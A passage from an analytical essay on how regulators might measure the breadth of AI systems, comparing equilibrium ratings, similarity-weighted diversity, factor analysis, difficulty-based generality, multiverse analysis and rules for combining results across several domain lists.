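*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also resists the effect of copied tasks, but uses a different game. Two players each pick a model, and a third picks the task they compete on, looking for tasks that separate the models rather than the hardest tasks. The method finds the most stable equilibrium, where players would lose as much as possible by switching to another choice. It then rates each choice by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Marris and colleagues prove that adding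 an exact copy of a model or task changes none of the ratings.

On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, four models tied for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had its own strength, such as writing code or summarising. Real domains are rarely exact copies, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a related study, also tested near-copies by adding up to 1,000 nearly redundant prompts designed to distort the results. The rankings from its equilibrium method degraded gracefully, while those from Elo, the rating system used in chess, became increasingly skewed.

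These methods handle copies better than mergers. Adding a "translation and chess" domain beside the two originals wouldn't affect the Nash ratings of X and Y, because the test player could already mix the two. If the merged domain replaced the originals, only the scores of 55 and 50 would remain, and X would win.

The larger problem for a regulator is that a rating compares systems with each other. A developer's legal status could change because a competitor released a model, even if the developer's own model and the list of domains stayed the same. An official also can't learn from a tie for first place how many things each model can do. Duplicate-proof ratings work well for leaderboards, but a breadth threshold needs a measure that scores each system on its own.

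### Where the similarities would come from

An effective number meets that condition, but someone has to assign a similarity value to every pair of domains. A list of ten domains has 45 pairs, and a list of 47 has 1,081. Each of these values could affect a company's legal status.

The taxonomy itself is the easiest source of similarity values, and *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) suggests using a taxonomic tree when no better data exist. Leinster and Cobbold did this with six butterfly species in the Ecuadorian rainforest, counting species in the same genus as 0.5 similar and all others as unrelated. At order 2, the treetops have an effective 3.7 species and the undergrowth 3.2 when similarities are ignored. Including similarities reverses the ranking, lowering the treetops to 2.4 and the undergrowth to 2.8, because most of the butterflies in the treetops belong to one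 genus.

Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but in this case any value above about 0.2 puts the undergrowth ahead at order 2. A regulator could likewise check whether any system's status depended on the exact value it chose. However, similarities calculated from a taxonomy's tree will reproduce any errors in that tree. For example, if the tree puts the two kinds of long-term memory on separate main branches, they will count as unrelated.

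A regulator could instead compare what the domains involve. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the example of listing traits and calculating the fraction on which two species agree, either because both have the trait or because neither does. The traits of a domain might include whether it requires arithmetic, images or long inputs. This is more work, and it has a problem similar to that of splitting domains, because someone could make two domains look more or less alike by splitting one trait into five.

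Leinster and Cobbold anticipate the objection that this is subjective. They reply that diversity itself is subjective, since it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. For example, two strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across their whole genomes, but they may differ greatly in the small region that determines how the immune system recognises them. Someone studying immunity should compare only that region.

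That reply works well for a scientist, who can publish one figure for genetic diversity and another for immune recognition. A regulator with a single threshold has to choose one measure of similarity, though the purpose of its rule can narrow the choice. If the concern is that one system could replace workers in many occupations, tasks are similar when the same people do them. If the concern is unexpected abilities, domains are similar when success in one predicts success in the other, which a statistician could probably measure.

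### If all the scores rise together

Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, is the obvious tool for measuring it. Researchers who apply this and similar methods to AI test scores usually find one large general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that a single dimension of overall capability accounted for much of the pattern in benchmark results. A second, smaller dimension separated out models that were relatively good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

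In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac also found a strong general factor, using 591 models and 12 tests, and a smaller factor that covered knowledge, reading and writing. An earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, favoured three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

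Simpler comparisons also give mixed results. GPT-4 came first on seven of AgentBench's eight tasks, as a strong general factor would predict. But in the Atari results that Lanctot and colleagues analysed, the eight agents ranked in a different order in each of the 54 games, although most of the agents were variants of one program. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles and on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and found that a higher score on one didn't reliably mean a higher score on the other.

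If a regulator used correlations as similarities, a strong general factor would make the effective number nearly useless. For *n* equally weighted domains that are all similar to each other by the same amount *r*, the formula gives

*D* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

at any order. With ten domains and a similarity of 0.8, the result is 1.22. A chatbot that passed all ten domains would have an effective breadth of 1.22, and a program that passed only one would have a breadth of 1. At 0.95, the chatbot's figure would be 1.05. The better general systems became at everything, the more closely their scores would move together, and the narrower they would all appear.

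The best reply is that a correlation describes the group of models tested and doesn't show that the domains have similar content. Scores in French law and organic chemistry may rise together because the same few companies keep adding data and computing power, even if a lawyer's work doesn't resemble a chemist's. Epoch AI raises much the same question about its own result, which could arise because skills generalise well from one benchmark to another or because developers are working on all the benchmarks at once.

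The correlation between scores in two domains can depend heavily on which models are included. If five chatbots score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in law, and each gets the same score in chemistry, the correlation is 1. Adding two specialists, one with 100 in law and zero in chemistry and the other with the reverse, lowers it to about −0.1, although the tests and the chatbots' scores have not changed. A regulator that calculated similarities from the chatbots alone would conclude that law and chemistry were one domain, and could not then distinguish a chatbot from either specialist.

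Similarity of content is therefore the better choice for a breadth rule, even though it requires more judgement. Correlations could still show which tests are redundant for a particular kind of model, saving developers the cost of running them. They could also show when a pass count has become an indirect measure of overall capability.

### Measuring generality by difficulty

Another approach doesn't use domains. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed judging a system's generality by how its results change as questions get harder, regardless of subject. By their definition, a fully general system answers every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, while a specialist answers some very hard questions and fails some very easy ones.

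Let ψ(*h*) be the fraction of questions at difficulty *h* that a system answers correctly. The method uses two quantities:

- **Capability** is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- **Spread** is *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²), which is zero if the system answers everything up to a certain level and then stops.

Generality is 1 ÷ *S*, so a lower spread means a more general system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this measure on puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easy ones with other patterns. They scored well for capability but below most of the human participants for generality. Calculating these scores did not require sorting the puzzles into types.

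Dhar and colleagues recommend this approach and argue that its results don't change when someone relabels the tasks. They are right about relabelling, since the formula contains no labels. But the formula they print for spread isn't equivalent to the original. Under theirs, a system that answers everything up to level 4 comes out less general than one that stops at level 2, whereas the original gives both a spread of zero.

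Merging or splitting domains therefore doesn't change the measure, but the choice of questions does. Suppose a test covers chess and law, with questions from difficulty 0 to 4.

| System | Questions on chess | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both subjects perfectly up to level 2, then nothing | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Answers all chess questions and no law questions | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
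| Same chess specialist | 90% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Same chess specialist | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of questions on each subject, the measure distinguishes two systems with the same capability, as a regulator would want. As the share of chess questions grows, the specialist's measured generality rises, reaching its maximum when every question is about chess. A developer who couldn't regroup the domains could instead try to influence which questions went into the test.

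The measure also does not distinguish between two different weaknesses. A system that knows both subjects but gets a random half of its answers wrong at every level has the same curve, and so the same spread, as the chess specialist. A rule meant to restrict broad systems should treat this broad but unreliable system differently from the narrow but excellent specialist. To tell them apart, an examiner would have to sort each system's wrong answers by subject.

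The examiner also needs a single difficulty scale for chess and law, but hard questions in one may not be comparable to hard questions in the other. Romero and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each ability. Deciding that half the questions at each level should be about chess and half about law already treats them as two domains of equal weight.

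## Reporting breadth at several levels of detail

Each of these measures depends on a list of domains, a table of similarities or a mix of questions. A regulator could score each system on several lists and publish all the results instead of choosing one. Psychologists do something similar when they suspect that a finding depends on how they sorted their data, as do statisticians when they check rankings of countries.

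### One study, 120 ways to prepare the data

Before analysing data, researchers have to sort answers into categories, combine some measurements and leave out others. Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious* that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed **multiverse analysis** in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. In this method, researchers list the reasonable options at each step and repeat the analysis for every consistent combination.

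The example is a pair of studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius on fertility, religion and politics. Single women in the fertile part of their menstrual cycle reported being less religious than other single women, while women in relationships showed the opposite pattern. The result was statistically significant in both studies, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than 5% of the time.

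Steegen and colleagues identified five choices behind this result. One was which days of the cycle to count as fertile, for which they found five options in earlier papers by Durante and collaborators. Another was whether to treat women who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, treat them as in a relationship, or leave them out. Together, the five choices gave 120 ways to prepare the data from the first study (275 participants) and 210 ways for the second (502 participants).

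| Outcome | Versions of the data | Versions with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 210 | 42% |
| Views on economic policy | 210 | 8% |
| Views on social issues | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 210 | 57% |

The original analysis found a significant result for every outcome except economic policy. For social issues, significance depended mostly on how the analyst classified women in the ambiguous dating category. The result was almost always significant when the analyst grouped them with single women, and never when the analyst grouped them with women in relationships. Steegen and colleagues point out that a clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the number of versions to 40 and 70.

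Splitting or keeping each of the ten branches of Hendrycks and colleagues' tree gives 1,024 lists of domains, which form a multiverse of the same kind. With a pass mark of half the points, GPT-5 passes more than half of the domains on 852 lists, exactly half on 57 and fewer than half on 115. GPT-4 passes fewer than half on all 1,024. The claim that GPT-4 is narrow therefore holds whichever branches are split, and the claim that GPT-5 is general holds for most choices.

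Steegen and colleagues say their method gives no single value and no threshold for calling a result robust, and they advise reserving judgement when the versions conflict. A scientist can do that, but a regulator has to decide whether the developer needs permission.

### How auditors test a ranking of countries

A composite indicator combines many statistics into one index, such as a ranking of countries by innovation. The OECD and Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that a dimension with more statistics can end up with more weight, as speed did on the list of 47 narrow abilities.

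The handbook recommends that index builders try leaving out individual statistics, changing the weights and using different formulas, and then report each country's rank with upper and lower bounds. It also recommends that they identify which of their choices changes the ranks most. The Joint Research Centre still carries out such checks, for example in its *JRC Statistical Audit of the 2025 Network Readiness Index* (2026).

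The Global Innovation Index, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, is a good example because it has several levels. Its 2025 edition sorts 78 indicators into 21 groups, the groups into seven "pillars", and the pillars into two halves, innovation inputs and outputs. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, recalculated the ranking 5,000 times, varying the pillar weights, the type of average and the treatment of missing data. They gave each economy a range covering its rank in 90% of the runs.

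The range of ranks spanned less than ten places for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 for seven. Brunei Darussalam, officially ranked 88th, had a range of 33 places, and the auditors advise readers not to take its rank at face value. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to a stricter rule on missing data.

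The audit supports most of the ranking. It tested how much each pillar should count, but it used the same seven pillars in every run. An audit of AI breadth would have to vary the domains themselves.

### Turning five results into one decision

The five groupings from the earlier rescoring have 1, 4, 9, 10 and 47 domains. In that order, GPT-5 passes 100%, 50%, 56%, 50% and 60% of them, and GPT-4 passes 0%, 25%, 22%, 20% and 30%. A law could restrict a system that crosses the threshold at one or more of these levels of detail, at three or more, or at all five.

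If the threshold is at least half of the domains, GPT-5 qualifies at every level and GPT-4 at none, so the "any", "most" and "all" rules give the same result. If the threshold is more than half, GPT-5 falls short at the levels with four and ten domains but qualifies at the other three, so the "any" and "most" rules restrict it and the "all" rule doesn't.

The table adds stricter pass marks and thresholds based on the average score. GPT-4 doesn't qualify at any level in any row.

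| Test at each level | Levels where GPT-5 qualifies | "Any" restricts it? | "Most" restricts it? | "All" restricts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of domains, pass mark 50% | 1, 4, 9, 10, 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than half, pass mark 50% | 1, 9, 47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least half, pass mark 60% | 9, 10, 47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than half, pass mark 60% | 9, 47 | Yes | No | No |
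| At least half, pass mark 100% | None | No | No | No |
| Average of at least 55% | 1, 9, 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average of at least 60% | 9 | Yes | No | No |

The rules agree in only two of the seven rows. Even when several levels are reported, a regulator therefore still has to choose a pass mark and a threshold, and also has to decide how to combine the levels.

### Which mistakes each rule makes

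The "any" rule tends to restrict narrow systems, because one list that overcounts is enough to trigger it. The translation assistant scored on O\*NET covers 12 task statements but at most seven entries at each of the three coarser levels. With a threshold of ten, the "any" rule restricts this program, which only translates, while the other two rules do not. The "all" rule makes the opposite mistake of missing general systems, because one list with unhelpful boundaries is enough to exempt a system.

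Suppose each of five levels of detail gives the wrong result for 10% of systems, and these errors are independent. The "any" rule would then wrongly restrict 41% of narrow systems and the "all" rule would miss 41% of general ones, while the "most" rule would get fewer than 1% of either group wrong. Real levels regroup the same test answers, so their errors tend to coincide and the "most" rule has a smaller advantage in practice.

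The advantage can be small. With GPT-5's scores and a threshold of at least half, the developer could escape the "all" rule by making the model one point worse at auditory processing. The perception group would drop from ten points out of 20 to nine, and GPT-5 would pass only one of the four groups. If the model lost a second point in auditory processing, that domain would fail too. GPT-5 would then fall short at the levels of four, nine and ten, and escape the "most" rule as well. It would escape the "any" rule only if its total fell below 50, which would take a loss of at least eight points.

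The "all" rule in effect lets each developer pick the official level that suits it best. Lagüera González and colleagues tried a similar approach, called "benefit of the doubt", which gives each economy the pillar weights that produce its highest score. They required each pillar to contribute between 5% and 20% of an economy's score. The results had a correlation of 0.995 with the published scores, which they attributed partly to those limits. For AI, the number of official levels similarly limits a developer's choice. GPT-5's developer can lower its share to 50% by choosing among the five levels above, or to 36% by choosing freely among the 1,024 lists.

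Whether it is worse to wrongly restrict a system or to miss one depends on what the law requires. If a general system's developer only has to publish documentation, "any" is a reasonable rule. If the developer needs approval before training, a wrong restriction could stop a harmless product, but a missed system could be the one the law was written for. Neither "any" nor "all" is easy to defend in that case, and "most" is probably a better starting point, provided that the levels aren't near-copies of each other.

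### Why the levels have to come before the scores

Adding a level can only make the "any" rule stricter and the "all" rule looser. Developers would therefore argue for fewer levels under "any" and for more under "all". Under "most", they could gain from adding levels or from removing them.

If a system must pass more than half the domains to qualify at a level, GPT-5 qualifies at three of the five levels. Adding or removing a single level could end that majority. GPT-5's developer could reasonably argue that a list with one domain can't measure breadth, and without that level the model qualifies at two of four. The developer could instead propose adding the two-domain split into fluid and crystallised intelligence that Jolakoski and colleagues used. GPT-5 passes only one of those two domains, so it would qualify at three of six levels, which is also not a majority.

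An official who wanted to restrict GPT-5 could respond by proposing the other ten-domain version of CHC theory, which merges the two kinds of long-term memory and splits speed. GPT-5 passes six of those ten domains. All these proposals have a published source and a respectable argument, so anyone who has seen the scores can choose the one that gives the result they want. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix the set of levels before testing and use the same set for every developer.

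Levels fixed in advance can be the wrong ones. Steegen and colleagues point out that researchers who preregister an analysis can still commit to an arbitrary choice, and that readers can't see what the alternatives would have shown. A developer could also lobby for a convenient level years ahead.

When someone proposes a new level, the regulator could rescore existing systems and publish who would benefit. Lagüera González and colleagues did something like this for a measure of youthful population added to the innovation index in 2025. They found that it correlated at −0.76 with the overall index and tended to favour African countries. They thought the measure had conceptual value but recommended treating it as context instead of a core part of the index. A breadth regulator could likewise report a proposed level for a few years before counting it.

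The five levels also come from a single theory of human abilities, so comparing them tests how finely to divide the theory's content but not whether that content is right. The OECD's nine domains, four of which involve vision, social interaction or physical movement, would help check the content. If the regulator wants the published range to reflect disagreement about which abilities to include, the range has to cover lists from more than one taxonomy.

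### Whether five numbers are worse than one

Reporting several numbers could make it harder for a company planning a model to predict whether it will need permission. Burden and colleagues wanted clear and objective criteria for their test for a similar reason. But if the law fixed the rule for combining the levels, there would still be a single result, and in some cases it would be more stable. Under a "more than half" rule with only the ten broad abilities, the one-point correction to GPT-5's working memory score would have exempted the model from the restriction. With all five levels, the correction doesn't change the result under any of the three rules.

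The objection is stronger when a system is close to the threshold at several levels, as the two lost points for auditory processing showed. One response is for the law to restrict systems that qualify at every level, leave alone those that qualify at none, and send the rest to an official. The official would have a deadline, and a stated default would apply until the decision. With a threshold of more than half, GPT-5 would go to review and GPT-4 wouldn't.

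This brings back the individual judgement that makes the European Commission's exceptions hard to predict, but the official would at least know which question was in dispute. GPT-5 qualifies on the list of nine domains but not on the list of ten, and the lists differ only in whether long-term memory counts as one domain or two.

Reporting both lists can be useful even though they share eight domains, because closely related measures can disagree about individual cases. In the innovation index, for example, the input and output halves have a correlation of 0.90, and all seven pillars are closely related to the overall index. Yet depending on the pillar, between 47% and 76% of economies have a pillar rank at least ten places away from their overall rank.

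The overlap between lists is a better objection to giving each one a full vote. The handbook says that the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but that correlation alone isn't enough to decide whether to reduce their weight, because they may still measure different things. A regulator could let the lists of nine and ten domains share one vote. At the "more than half" threshold, GPT-5 would then qualify on 2.5 votes out of four instead of three out of five. The "most" rule would still restrict it, but the count would no longer treat all five lists as independent.

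People will also quote whichever figure suits them. GPT-5's developer could truthfully tell officials that the model passes half of the domains and tell customers that it passes 60%. People can also easily leave out ranges. WAM's *China ranks 10th in WIPO Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) gives China's rank in the newest edition without a range.

The regulator could name one main figure in advance and always print it with its range, for example "5 of 10 domains; 50–60% on lists of 4 to 47 domains". Some people would still quote only part of this, but selective quotation is easier to correct when the other figures are in the same official document than when the developer has published a single list of its own.

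### Publishing the profile without a total

A regulator could avoid combining levels by publishing every domain score and no summary figure. The handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary figure can capture something real and attract policymakers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who object that its weights are arbitrary. It doesn't take a side, but it recommends breaking an index down into its parts. In its example, an index of technological achievement, Finland is very strong in human skills and in adopting recent innovations, while Japan is strong in creating technology but weaker in skills. A government deciding what to improve would learn more from this breakdown than from either country's rank.

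The same is true of GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

A profile still depends on how domains are grouped. A chart with ten bars has two short ones for long-term memory where a chart with nine has one. A profile also doesn't determine whom to restrict. If the law says only that general systems need approval, officials will have to combine the scores using their own judgment, and two of them could reach different answers from the same chart.

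The law could instead name particular abilities and restrict any system that reaches a set score in, say, both planning and memory storage. Splitting mathematics into five domains wouldn't affect such a rule. But the rule would no longer be about breadth, and it couldn't cover the unexpected abilities that worry Aguirre.

The full profile is still worth publishing alongside the decision. With all 47 scores and their weights, a developer who thinks the official levels are unfair, or a critic who thinks they are too lenient, could rerun the rule on their own list and show which boundary changed the answer.
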